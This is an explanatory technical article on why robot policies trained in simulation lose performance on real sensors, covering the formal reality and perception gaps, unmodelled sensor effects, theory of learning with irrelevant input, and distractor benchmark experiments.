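# Sensory Overload in Embodied AI: From Simulated to Real Sensor Input

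## What changes when a robot leaves the simulator

Embodied AI senses and acts through a body, which may be simulated or physical, such as a robot arm or a self-driving car. Engineers train many of these systems in a simulator, a program that computes how bodies move and what their sensors would register, then run them on real machines. Performance often drops at that point. Simulators differ from the real world in sensing and in other ways. An informal explanation for the drop is "sensory overload", meaning that real cameras, depth sensors and joint encoders deliver more than a system trained on clean simulated input can handle, but the phrase groups several different faults under one name.

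The main argument for simulation is its low cost. Every hour of data from a physical robot requires the machine, an operator, and someone to put the objects back after each attempt. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, call the marginal cost of simulated interaction negligible, and the simulator also labels every contact, position and success exactly. But its physics is approximate. Even so, some robots trained in simulation work well with real sensors. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, report that simulators running thousands of robots in parallel have led to large advances in four-legged walking, manipulation and drone racing, where learned controllers have beaten human champions.

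### An arm and a cup

A robot arm that has to pick up a cup follows a policy, a learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next action. In this example, the policy is a neural network. Many times a second, the network receives an observation, which is everything the sensors supply at one moment. An observation might include a colour image from a camera above the table, along with the joint angles and gripper position, which are examples of proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own body. The network then outputs a small movement. During training, the simulator draws the image, calculates how the movement affects the cup, and gives a reward when the cup leaves the table. After enough attempts, the engineers copy the network onto a physical arm's computer. This is sim-to-real transfer, which NVIDIA's *What Is Sim-to-Real?*, a lesson for people learning to program such arms,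 describes as training a policy entirely or primarily in simulation and deploying it on hardware.

Some policies are far larger, such as vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA is a pretrained network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the cup on the shelf") and outputs robot movements. It cuts each image into pieces and represents each piece as a vector called a visual token. More or larger images usually mean more tokens and more computation.

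The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues models all such robots as partially observable Markov decision processes. At time $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, which includes where the cup stands, how heavy it is and how far each joint has turned. The robot takes an action $a_t$, and the transition model $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next state. The robot receives only an observation $z_t$, which the observation model $O(z_t \mid s_t)$ produces from the state. This model accounts for the lens, lighting and electronics. From its past observations and actions the robot forms a belief $b_t$, a probability distribution over possible states, and the policy $\pi$ maps the belief to an action. In practice, a short list of features extracted from the images and joint readings usually replaces the belief.

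A simulator, by contrast, stores $s_t$ exactly. Exact information of this kind, which no real sensor could supply, is called privileged information. Training can use it deliberately, for instance by ending an attempt whenever the arm touches the table even slightly. The physical arm then has to operate without it.

### The three gaps

The reality gap is the whole difference between the simulated and the real environment. Aljalbout and colleagues define its two main parts separately. The dynamics gap compares how the two worlds move:

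$$G_{\text{dyn}}(\mathcal{M}_s, \mathcal{M}_r) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{M}_r}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big]$$

The perception gap compares what the sensors return:

$$G_{\text{perc}}(\mathcal{M}_s, \mathcal{M}_r) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \mathcal{S}_r}\big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

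Here $\mathcal{M}_s$ and $\mathcal{M}_r$ are the simulated and the real decision problem. $O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of observations that the simulated sensors could give in state $s$, and $O_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution for the real sensors. $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are; the survey does not specify which measure to use. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states $\mathcal{S}_r$ that occur in reality. To estimate the perception gap for the cup, one would put a real cup and a simulated cup in the same place under the same lamp, compare the images, and repeat for many places and lamps.

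This formula does not measure the amount of sensor data. The gap widens when a third of the pixels in a real depth image are blank, but it need not widen when a camera sends ten times as many frames. The formula also does not include the policy, so new wallpaper behind the table counts toward the gap even if walls have no effect on the network's output.

What the owner of the arm cares about is the third quantity, the performance gap. It starts from the expected return of a policy in an environment $\mathcal{M}$:

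$$J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mathcal{M})}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t R(s_t, \pi(b_t))\Big]$$

A trajectory $\tau$ is one attempt from start to finish, $R$ is the reward at each step, $T$ here is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write $J_{\text{sim}}$ for the return in the simulator and $J_{\text{real}}$ for the return on the physical robot. The performance gap is the absolute difference between them:

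$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \big|\,J_{\text{real}}(\pi) - J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)\,\big|$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a lifted cup and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma$ so close to 1 that discounting hardly matters. An arm that succeeds in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and 60 of 100 real ones has a performance gap of 0.35. An arm that never moves has a gap of zero, because it fails every time in both settings. The survey states the aim of sim-to-real transfer as making this gap small, but that aim only makes sense if the return must also be high.

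The size of the perception gap does not determine the size of the performance gap. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences that remain. Domain randomization aims for this robustness by randomly varying the simulator's appearance, sensors or physics during training, so that reality looks like one more variation. A policy can also score well in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator, then fail on hardware. NVIDIA uses "sim-to-real gap" for the difference in performance, while the survey reserves "reality gap" for the difference between the environments. This inconsistent terminology causes much of the confusion in casual talk about "the gap".

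A drop from 95 to 60 also does not show that the sensors caused it. The real cup may be more slippery than the simulated one. The motors may respond late, or a mobile robot's battery voltage may drop under load and leave the joints with too little torque. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a mismatch between commanded and actual motion can dominate a robot's behaviour even when perception and physics are perfect. Errors also compound because an embodied system works in a loop. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team, includes continuous feedback in its definition of the field. If the arm misjudges the cup's position by a centimetre, a finger knocks it over, and the next image shows a cup lying on its side, which may never have appeared in the training data.

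### What simulated sensors leave out

Older or faster simulators, such as Gazebo Classic and early versions of MuJoCo, render colour camera images as if all light passed through a single point, an ideal pinhole. A real camera has a lens, which scatters bright light and washes out part of the picture (lens flare). The lens also focuses different colours in slightly different places, which leaves coloured fringes along edges. Many sensors read an image row by row, so fast-moving objects look slanted. This rolling shutter effect also occurs whenever a camera mounted on the robot's wrist moves quickly. Newer programs such as NVIDIA's Isaac Sim trace individual rays of light and render shadows and materials much more realistically, but Aljalbout and colleagues find that they still fall short of the variety of real scenes.

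Depth sensors measure the distance to the surface seen at each pixel. A simulator calculates that distance exactly from the scene's geometry. Real depth images have holes. Some surfaces lie in a "depth shadow", where the sensor's light or its second camera cannot reach, sunlight interferes with the measurement, and the values come in coarse steps. The uncertainty varies with distance and with the material of the surface. Data tend to go missing at the edges of objects, where depth changes abruptly, which is a problem for the arm because the gripper needs a good reading at the rim of the cup. Even so, robot builders often prefer depth to colour for sim-to-real work, because colour images are harder to simulate convincingly and the remaining mismatch is larger.

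Simulators also simplify lidar, the laser scanner on many self-driving cars. They trace a line from the sensor and record where it first meets an object. A real beam widens as it travels, and the strength of its echo depends on the material it hits and the angle at which it hits. Interference specific to each device adds errors. Driving simulators used in research, such as CARLA, approximate some of these effects and miss others.

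The sensors that track motion and position get less attention. An inertial measurement unit combines accelerometers and gyroscopes to track motion, and its small errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. GPS signals bounce off buildings and arrive by several paths at once. Simulators often leave out both effects, along with the time a reading takes to arrive. They also treat communication inside the robot as nearly perfect. On a real robot, messages come late or get lost, and a safety routine may then slow the robot to a stop in a way its training never included.

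The most consequential simplification may be the noise itself. Many simulators add an independent random error to each reading, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of fixed width. Real errors are often correlated in time: if the sensor places the cup too far left now, it will probably do so again a thirtieth of a second later. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. If each reading has a typical error of 5 millimetres and the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings has a typical error of 5 divided by the square root of 25, or 1 millimetre. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is

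$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big) = \frac{25}{25}\,(1 + 24 \times 0.5) = 13 \text{ mm}^2,$$

which is a typical error of 3.6 millimetres. A policy that has learned in simulation to smooth over successive frames has learned a trick that works much less well on the real arm. This is one way in which, as Aljalbout and colleagues put it more generally, a policy can overfit to simple Gaussian noise.

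The scene matters as well as the sensor. Simulated rooms tend to have tidy layouts, generic materials and simple lighting, while a real kitchen might have a second cup, a patterned cloth, a reflection in the kettle or someone's sleeve in view.

These changes add to the robot's input in some ways and take away from it in others. The real colour image has more texture, glare and objects than the simulated one, but the depth image has holes in it and the cup's exact position is no longer available. The term "overload" describes only what is added. The survey lists possible causes of failure but does not measure how many dropped cups each one accounts for. Measuring that requires experiments that change one thing at a time.

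### Four meanings of overload

The amount of raw sensor data rises steeply when a robot leaves the simulator. A small policy might take one colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, 20 times a second. With one byte each for red, green and blue, that is 84 × 84 × 3 × 20 = 423,360 bytes, or about 0.42 megabytes, per second. A robot with three cameras of 1280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames per second produces 3 × 1280 × 720 × 3 × 30 = 248,832,000 bytes, or about 249 megabytes, per second uncompressed, which is roughly 590 times as much.

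The extra bytes from an expensive camera need not reach the policy. If the engineers shrink each image to 84 by 84 pixels before the network receives it, the network gets as many values as it got from the simulator. But a cup handle 12 pixels wide in the full image is then less than one pixel wide, so the policy receives almost none of the camera's data about the handle.

So it helps to keep apart four complaints that all go by the same name.

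A robot may receive more sensor input than it can process in time. For example, three cameras may send frames faster than its computer can run the network on them. This is literal overload, and it depends on the computer as much as on the scene.

Some of a real robot's sensor input may be irrelevant to its task. A distractor is anything in the observation that could change without changing the best action, such as a television flickering behind the table or the colour of the cloth. A distractor can worsen the robot's performance even when its computer has enough time to process all the input, if the policy has learned to depend on it.

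In use, a robot's sensor input may differ from the data its model was trained on, which machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. This does not depend on the amount of input. For example, fog on the lens removes detail, but a network trained only on sharp images may still fail on foggy ones.

The input may also be out of date. Observation staleness is the age of an observation when the robot executes an action based on it. If a person slides the cup along the table at 20 centimetres per second and the arm acts on an image 150 milliseconds old, the gripper closes 3 centimetres from where the cup now is. Staleness can come from slow computation, late messages, or the common practice of predicting an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out in one go. Towards the end of the chunk, the robot is acting on an old image, even if that image contained little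 data.

One incident can involve several of these problems. A crowd walking past the table is irrelevant to the grasp, may be unlike anything in training, and may slow down a system that tracks every person. But the remedies differ. For example, using smaller images may help an arm that reacts too late without helping one that was trained without glare.

### The human analogy and where it fails

Psychologists were measuring overload long before robots had useful cameras. Miller (1960), in *Information Input Overload and Psychopathology*, drew on a review of more than a thousand articles and argued that nerve cells, individual people and whole groups show comparable performance curves as their input increases, and perhaps comparable defences against it. He hoped the pattern would explain some of the psychopathology of everyday life. Taylor (1971), in *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information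 Overload*, a report for the Canadian government, describes the curve. Output first rises roughly in proportion to input, then levels off at the system's capacity, and finally falls towards zero. In a 1957 experiment, people responded to numerals projected on a screen. As the numerals came faster, people made more errors, and the amount of information that got through levelled off and then declined. Similarly, a cat's motor neuron responded to every electrical pulse at rates up to 28 per second, but to only every other pulse at 42 per second and every fourth at 91.

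The theory has had critics, including the psychologist Donald Laming, whose objection Taylor reports. Miller borrowed the idea of channel capacity from Claude Shannon, whose mathematical definition assumes that a message is in the best possible code and that coding can take as long as it needs. A person reading numerals on a screen doesn't meet these conditions, so Laming argues that their breakdown can't count as exceeding a capacity in Shannon's sense. Practice also changes the result. In one study, people at first took longer to choose among four lights than between two, but the difference disappeared after enough training.

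Rudd and Rudd (1986), in *Coping with Information Load*, distinguish the information available to people from the load they actually take in, and object that early experiments forced input on people who would otherwise have screened it. In the studies they review of shoppers and of clinical psychologists, who had no explicit time limits, more information mostly improved judgement or left it unchanged. This suggests that time pressure causes much of the harm attributed to the amount of information. The same distinction between available information and load applies to the robot with three cameras. Its cameras supply 249 megabytes per second, but if engineers shrink every image to 84 by 84 pixels, the network takes in about 1.9. People, however, screen by relevance. Taylor describes an experiment in which people saw rows of letters for a twentieth of a second and could report only four or five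 letters, yet could read out any single row almost perfectly if a tone indicated it just afterwards. Shrinking an image discards detail regardless of relevance, so the handle of the cup loses as much as the pattern of the tablecloth.

The current psychological meaning of sensory overload is even further from anything in a robot. Weyn, Greven and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory processing sensitivity and overstimulation in daily life*, describe it as occurring when the volume, intensity or diversity of stimuli exceeds a person's capacity to process them and the stimuli become aversive. They prompted healthy adults five times a day to report on their surroundings and their state. People felt more overstimulated when they were with other people, when sights and sounds were unpleasant, and when they were tired or in a bad mood. Being in a public place made no reliable difference. Whether the same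 surroundings overload someone can therefore depend on the person and their state at the time.

A busy scene does not overload a neural network with a fixed input size the way it can overload a person. An 84 by 84 colour image is 21,168 numbers whether it shows a blank wall or a crowd, and an ordinary network of fixed design performs the same multiplications and additions on both. Nor does the network tire after processing many crowded images. But it returns a movement for any image of the right size, and if the image is unlike those in training, that movement may drive the gripper into a kettle. Other people can see when an overloaded person slows down, looks away or complains, whereas the robot may move as smoothly as ever until it hits something, unless its builders have added a separate check on the input.

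Miller's curve does have a real counterpart in systems whose work grows with the input, such as a program that tracks each pedestrian separately or a VLA that receives more visual tokens from additional cameras. A busy street or a second camera can give the computer more work than it can finish in time. This causes delays or dropped frames, which an engineer can measure by timing the system.

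## Theory: what irrelevant and unfamiliar input costs a learner

Irrelevant input, such as a television flickering behind a robot arm's table, lengthens training because the arm's policy must learn to ignore it. Once it does, the television has no effect. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, theorists measure the training required as sample complexity, the number of attempts a learner needs before its policy comes within a chosen margin of the best one. For unfamiliar input, they study how far a finished policy's success rate can fall when a real camera replaces the simulated one.

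### Three facts among a hundred and three

Efroni, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information*, gave the problem of irrelevant input a precise form, the Exogenous Markov Decision Process or ExoMDP. The learner observes the state directly, as a list of $n$ factors with $S$ possible values each. At most $k$ of them, a small number, make up the endogenous part, which responds to the agent's actions and settles the reward. All the others are exogenous and change on their own. The learner doesn't know which are which. The paper's example is a person walking a forest trail while birds fly overhead: the birds' movements follow patterns over time, but they don't affect where the walker should step. Writing $s_{\text{en}}$ and $s_{\text{ex}}$ for the two parts of the state,

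$$T(s' \mid s, a) = T_{\text{en}}(s'_{\text{en}} \mid s_{\text{en}}, a)\; T_{\text{ex}}(s'_{\text{ex}} \mid s_{\text{ex}}), \qquad R(s,a) = R_{\text{en}}(s_{\text{en}}, a).$$

The exogenous part can be as complicated as the world makes it, provided that neither part influences the other.

Suppose the arm's task depends on three yes/no facts: whether the gripper is open, whether it surrounds the cup, and whether the cup is off the table. These give $2^3 = 8$ states. Adding 100 irrelevant yes/no facts, such as whether the lamp is on, gives $2^{103}$ states, or about $10^{31}$. If a learner treats every combination as new, nothing it learned with the lamp off helps it when the lamp is on. Visiting each state once would take it about 300 trillion years at a billion states per second.

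Efroni and colleagues prove that their algorithm, ExoRL, avoids this. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best, and the number of attempts is at most proportional to

$$A\, S^{3k} H^2 (S^k + H^2)\, k^3 \log\!\Big(\frac{nSAH}{\delta}\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\Big),$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an attempt, and $\eta$ a measure of how hard the endogenous states are to reach. The total number of factors, $n$, appears only inside the logarithm. With 4 actions, 50 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, going from 3 factors to 103 raises the logarithm from 10.1 to 13.6. The irrelevant facts multiply the number of states by about $10^{30}$ and the bound on attempts by 1.35.

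The bound is useful for showing how the number of attempts grows, but not for estimating the number itself. If $\epsilon$ and $\eta$ are both 0.1 and the unstated constant is 1, the bound is about $10^{15}$ attempts for a problem with eight relevant states, which any reasonable program would solve in far fewer.

A learner can't identify the irrelevant factors just by testing whether its actions affect each one. Closing the gripper moves the cup only when the gripper surrounds it, so the learner has to reach that position before the test is informative, and it can't plan how to get there until it knows which factors matter. Also, if the arm's movements depend on the television during testing, the cup's position becomes correlated with the television. ExoRL handles both difficulties by building up, one time step at a time, a small collection of policies that together reach every endogenous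 state about as reliably as any policy could. Among the sets of factors that suffice for this, it favors small ones, which excludes the television because knowing its state never helps the arm reach a position.

The guarantee holds only if the engineers supply an upper limit on $k$ and a lower limit on $\eta$. Here $\eta$ means that, for each endogenous state at each step, either no policy reaches it or some policy does so with probability at least $\eta$. ExoRL's computing time grows much faster with the number of factors than the number of attempts it needs, because it searches through every set of up to $k$ factors. With up to 3 relevant factors out of 103, there are 182,208 sets, still far fewer than the $10^{31}$ states. With up to 10 out of 1,000, there are more than $10^{23}$, which can make the search impractical even when the learner needs few attempts.

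### Uncontrolled does not mean irrelevant

The arm can't control a conveyor belt that carries the cup past it, but it has to track the belt. In an ExoMDP the belt therefore counts towards the small part, making that part larger. Other researchers call any factor exogenous if actions don't affect it. Using that definition, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026) find in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* that the size of the exogenous part dominates their bound on regret, the reward a learner forgoes while it is still learning. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence. The favourable result of Efroni and colleagues therefore requires the exogenous part to be irrelevant to the task as well as outside the learner's control.

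Wan, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy that ignores everything it can't control may do worse than one that takes it into account. Their main example is a shop that orders stock but doesn't control demand. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret over $K$ attempts of $H$ steps grows as $Hr\sqrt{K}$ if the shop can't observe the exogenous state (the part it doesn't control), and as $H\sqrt{rK}$ if it can. Here $r$ measures how many independent ways the exogenous state can influence the outcome. If $r$ is 100, observing that state cuts the regret by a factor of about ten. An engineer who removed this kind of input to spare a robot from overload would slow its learning.

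### A robot that points its own camera

A camera on the arm's wrist violates the ExoMDP's central assumption. If one factor records whether the television is in view, turning the wrist towards the wall changes that factor. The factor is therefore endogenous by definition, although it is no more relevant to the cup than before. Everything else the camera can turn towards is added to the small endogenous part in the same way, and sample complexity grows exponentially with the number of factors in that part.

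The solution is to model the world separately from the image of it, as in the Exogenous Block Markov Decision Process, an earlier framework by some of the same researchers. The television has its own hidden state $e_t$, which evolves whether or not a camera faces it. The controllable state $s_t$ includes the camera's direction, and the image depends on both, $x_t \sim Q(s_t, e_t)$. Turning the wrist changes how much of $e_t$ appears in the image but does not change $e_t$. The framework also suits cameras better because it does not assume that the input is a list of labelled facts. The learner has to find an encoder, a function that recovers $s_t$ from the image.

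Most earlier work in this framework also required that $e_t$ be recoverable from every image, which is impossible when the camera points away from the television. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory*, drop this requirement. Their example is an agent that can switch a "noisy TV" on and off. Their algorithm, STEEL, makes the robot repeat a fixed sequence of actions. If the controllable state responds to actions without randomness, it must eventually settle into a cycle, while the television keeps changing. Images from the same point in the cycle, taken far enough apart in time, share their controllable state but have nearly independent noise. To decide whether two batches of images show the same controllable state, STEEL tries to train a classifier to tell them apart, and treats the states as the same if the classifier can't.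 The number of steps STEEL needs depends on the number of controllable states, on the logarithm of the number of candidate encoders, and at worst linearly on how long the noise takes to become nearly independent of its past, but not on how many states the noise can take.

Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on an image of nine identical mazes, of which the agent controls one. Each maze has 68 positions, and random walkers move through the other eight, which can take $68^8$ arrangements, or about 460 trillion. STEEL learned the correct encoder in all 20 runs, in about 41 million steps. A robot arm taking 20 steps a second would need 24 days to take that many. Earlier methods without STEEL's guarantee had needed only thousands or tens of thousands of steps on the same task. Levine and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their cautious sample counts and partly to the earlier networks'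 built-in bias toward attending to a single maze.

A real arm would violate several of STEEL's conditions. Its gripper sometimes slips, and even rare deviations from deterministic behaviour can make the algorithm fail. Its joints take a continuous range of positions, whereas STEEL requires a small finite set. Each image must also reveal the whole controllable state, including the cup's position, so the theory does not cover a robot that turns its camera away from the cup, though it does cover one that chooses which distractors it sees.

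### What ordinary training keeps and discards

ExoRL and STEEL are designed to find the relevant part of the input. Engineers more often train an encoder on a general task, such as predicting the next video frame, and hope that the information it keeps from each image will be useful later.

Video without a record of the actions is the hardest case. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, again use a grid of identical mazes. A viewer can't tell from the video which maze the agent controls, so an encoder trained on it would have to record the configuration of all of them. For the nine mazes in STEEL's test, that means distinguishing about $3 \times 10^{16}$ arrangements instead of 68. They prove that for any encoder that sorts images into at most $2^{1/(4\epsilon)-1}$ categories and then stays fixed, there is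 an environment where the resulting policy falls short of the best by more than $\epsilon$, however much video and later practice the learner gets. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limit is about 16.8 million categories. If the recordings included actions, learning in these environments would take only a moderate number of attempts.

This is a worst case, and Misra and colleagues expect video to be enough where the agent's own movement predicts the next frame better than anything else in view, as in many first-person games. Methods that guess the missing actions from video face a similar ambiguity, because the action, a moving camera or a distractor can each change the image. *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) concludes that observations alone are not generally enough to identify the true actions.

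When the robot's actions are recorded, a common method is to train the encoder to identify which action the robot took between two images. The television doesn't help with that, so the encoder can leave it out, but it can also leave out relevant objects that the robot doesn't control. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) gives the example of a game about catching falling fruit, where an encoder trained this way can lose the fruit. Training the encoder to predict future images keeps the fruit, but an encoder with limited capacity might use that capacity on a moving background, which is also predictable. A third method, temporal contrastive learning, trains the encoder to distinguish pairs of frames from the same stretch of video from pairs that aren't. Misra and colleagues construct a case where this method can't recover the agent's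 state at any level of exogenous noise, although next-frame prediction succeeds when the noise is low.

Unpredictable input can also disrupt exploration. Some learners receive a bonus for observations they failed to predict, which encourages them to try new things. *CIG* (2026) describes test mazes in which the visible floor changes to random colours whenever the agent issues a "drop" command. An agent that seeks prediction errors could in principle collect bonuses forever by repeating the command, without exploring the maze. A robot could do the same by pointing its camera at a television.

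### How far unfamiliar images can lower success

Now suppose training is over and only the sensing changes. The simulator's physics is exactly right, and the policy $\pi$ reacts to the current observation alone. In state $s$, the simulated arm takes action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_{\text{sim}}(a \mid s) = \sum_z O_{\text{sim}}(z \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid z),$$

and $\pi_{\text{real}}(a \mid s)$ is the same sum with the real sensor's distribution, $O_{\text{real}}$. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions $p$ and $q$ are: $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Assume that the distance between $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ and $\pi_{\text{real}}$ is at most $d$ in every state.

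Start a simulated and a real arm in the same state. It is always possible to draw their two actions jointly, each with its correct distribution, so that they agree with probability at least $1-d$. When they agree, identical physics carries both arms to the same next state, and the argument repeats. After $T$ steps they have agreed throughout with probability at least $(1-d)^T$, and in that case either both have lifted the cup or neither has. Their probabilities of success, $P_{\text{sim}}$ and $P_{\text{real}}$, therefore satisfy

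$$|P_{\text{real}} - P_{\text{sim}}| \le 1 - (1-d)^T \le Td.$$

With $d = 0.001$ and $T = 200$, which is ten seconds at 20 actions per second, the success rate can change by at most 0.18. Over a minute, or 1,200 steps, the limit rises to 0.70. Conversely, if an arm's success fell from 95% to 60% over 200 steps and the physics was identical, its action distribution must have differed by at least 0.0022 in some state. Small differences at each step can therefore add up to a large drop in success. The drop reaches the limit in tasks where every deviation causes failure, but stays far below it if the arm can correct itself.

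Because $d$ compares actions rather than images, it is unaffected by image differences that don't change what the policy does. Suppose the real camera has one dead pixel that always reads zero, while the simulator never renders that pixel as pure black. That pixel alone distinguishes every real image from every simulated one, so the two image distributions have a total variation distance of 1. Putting 1 into the formula gives a limit of 1, which rules nothing out. Yet a policy that ignores the pixel behaves identically in both worlds. Real sensors leave many such traces, including lens flare and time-correlated noise, so real and rendered images can probably almost always be told apart. A distance on raw pixels will then be close to its maximum whether the policy is robust or fragile.

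Comparing actions has a weakness of its own when movements are continuous. Suppose the arm's commands vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and the real camera shifts their average by 0.1 millimetre. The distance is then about 0.04, and the limit after 200 steps is 0.9997, although such a shift would rarely make the arm drop a cup. The performance difference lemma, an older result that Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, use to design a learning algorithm, takes account of how much each difference matters. Applied to the two arms, it gives

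$$P_{\text{sim}} - P_{\text{real}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim \text{real}}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi_{\text{sim}}(a \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{real}}(a \mid s_t)\big)\, Q_t(s_t, a)\Big].$$

$Q_t(s,a)$ is the probability of success if the arm takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ and then acts as it would in the simulator. A shift of 0.1 millimetre that leaves $Q_t$ unchanged adds nothing to the sum. The equation gives an exact value, not just a bound, but to use it an engineer needs to know which states the real arm visits.

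### Errors that compound

A robot can reach unfamiliar states even if its real cameras match the simulated ones perfectly. Many robots learn by imitation, copying the recorded actions of an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, observe that researchers usually treat this as ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the inputs in training and in use are independent draws from the same distribution. That assumption fails because a robot's actions influence what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell show that errors then compound, and their bound on regret grows with the square of the task's length.

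A short calculation shows where a square can come from. Suppose the learner makes an error with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step in the states the expert visits, each step can cost at most 1, and nobody knows how the learner behaves anywhere else. Its first error comes at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon$ and may spoil all $T - t + 1$ steps from there on. The expected loss is then at most

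$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) = \frac{\epsilon\, T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is about 20 steps out of 200, or 80 out of 400. The limit on the success rate grew only in proportion to $T$ because a failed attempt counts once in that rate, no matter how early it goes wrong.

The calculation assumes that the robot never recovers, which is pessimistic for an arm that can reach again. It also shows why a low error rate on the expert's recordings is weak evidence that the robot will perform well. If the expert never knocked over a cup, the recordings contain no fallen cups, so the error rate doesn't measure what the arm will do after it knocks one over.

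Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several rounds of interaction instead of on a fixed set of recordings. Later theory has made the benefit less clear. Viano and colleagues report a 2024 result by Foster and others that interaction's apparent advantage disappears when the learner's network can accurately represent the expert's policy. Often it can't, for example when a small network has to copy a large one. For that case, Viano and colleagues prove that a learner able to query the expert in the situations it reaches itself needs to represent only the expert's value function, meaning how well each action would turn out. Without stronger assumptions, that is not enough for any method that learns only from recordings. In simulated control tasks, their interactive method had its largest advantage when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

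A learner can cope with a huge amount of irrelevant input if its training method singles out the few facts that matter, so none of these results implies that a robot must fail because real cameras deliver more data than simulated ones. But the proofs cover algorithms that search through sets of factors or repeat loops of actions in a deterministic world, whereas engineers usually adjust a neural network step by step to raise a reward or copy a demonstration. None of these theorems guarantees that such a network will learn to ignore the television. The only way to find out is to change what is on the screen and see whether the arm moves differently.

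## Experiments that add or remove irrelevant detail

In a simulator, an engineer can play a video of traffic behind a task without changing the physics, so any drop in the score comes from the changed image. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built on this principle. Other researchers have instead removed irrelevant detail from a policy's input to see whether it performs better.

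### Six tasks with the scenery changed

The benchmark extends the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated tasks with a constant camera view and light and a plain background. Stone and colleagues used six of its tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, catching a ball in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a small arm, making a simple cheetah figure run, and making a simple walker figure walk. They replaced the background with real video clips, changed the colour of all objects, and moved the camera. A scale from 0 to 1 set the strength of each change. At camera scale 0.2, for example, the camera could be up to 18 degrees off in each angle and up to 1.3 times as far away as usual.

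The agents learned from images alone, by reinforcement learning, for 500,000 steps. Without distractors, the best agent scored an average of 836 out of 1,000. It used random cropping, which shifts each training image by a few pixels so that the network can't rely on exact positions. The same algorithm without cropping averaged 265.

Stone and colleagues first trained on clean images and added the changes only after training. The top methods lost half their score at camera scale 0.2 and at colour scale 0.6. They also lost half when a background video made up less than a tenth of its blend with the original scenery. The background test mixes two of the four complaints about overload, because the video was both irrelevant to the task and unlike anything in training. A moved camera is a purer case of unfamiliar input, since it adds nothing to the scene but changes where every joint appears in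 the image.

Agents that train with the distractors present are mostly familiar with them. This training helped a lot with backgrounds, somewhat with camera movement and hardly at all with colours. With more training videos, agents did worse on those videos and better on new ones, but the improvement soon levelled off. Moving distractors gave better results than still ones in this experiment, possibly because a moving background shows the agent something new in every frame.

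The three changes did more harm together than their separate effects would predict. In the "easy" setting, with camera and colour scales of 0.1, four videos and everything in motion, an agent that combined the QT-Opt algorithm with random cropping kept 80% of its clean score with only the camera moving, 97% with only the colours changing and 87% with only the videos. If the effects were independent, the agent would keep the product of these figures, 68%, under all three changes, but it kept 42%. In the "medium" setting, with scales of 0.2 and eight videos, the product was 39% and the agent kept 13%. Its average score there was 103, barely better than that of agents whose camera pointed backwards, away from the task. The combined result fell below the product in all 16 comparisons that Stone and colleagues made.

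Because these agents had trained with distractors, their low scores show that irrelevant detail makes learning harder, as expected from the theory of sample complexity. The difficulty may not be permanent, since training stopped at 500,000 steps and every method ran with its published settings, without tuning for the new benchmark.

Later methods perform much better, at least with distracting backgrounds. In *MaDi*, Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues (2024) trained agents without video backgrounds, then tested them on the suite at an intensity of 0.1. Their method learns to dim parts of the image, and they describe it as competitive with the best methods of the time on this test. On a related benchmark that changes only the background, it averaged 863 with an easy set of videos and 664 with a hard set that also hides the ground. Two of that benchmark's six tasks differ from those Stone and colleagues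 used, so these averages don't exactly measure progress on the original suite.

### A model that spends its capacity on the background

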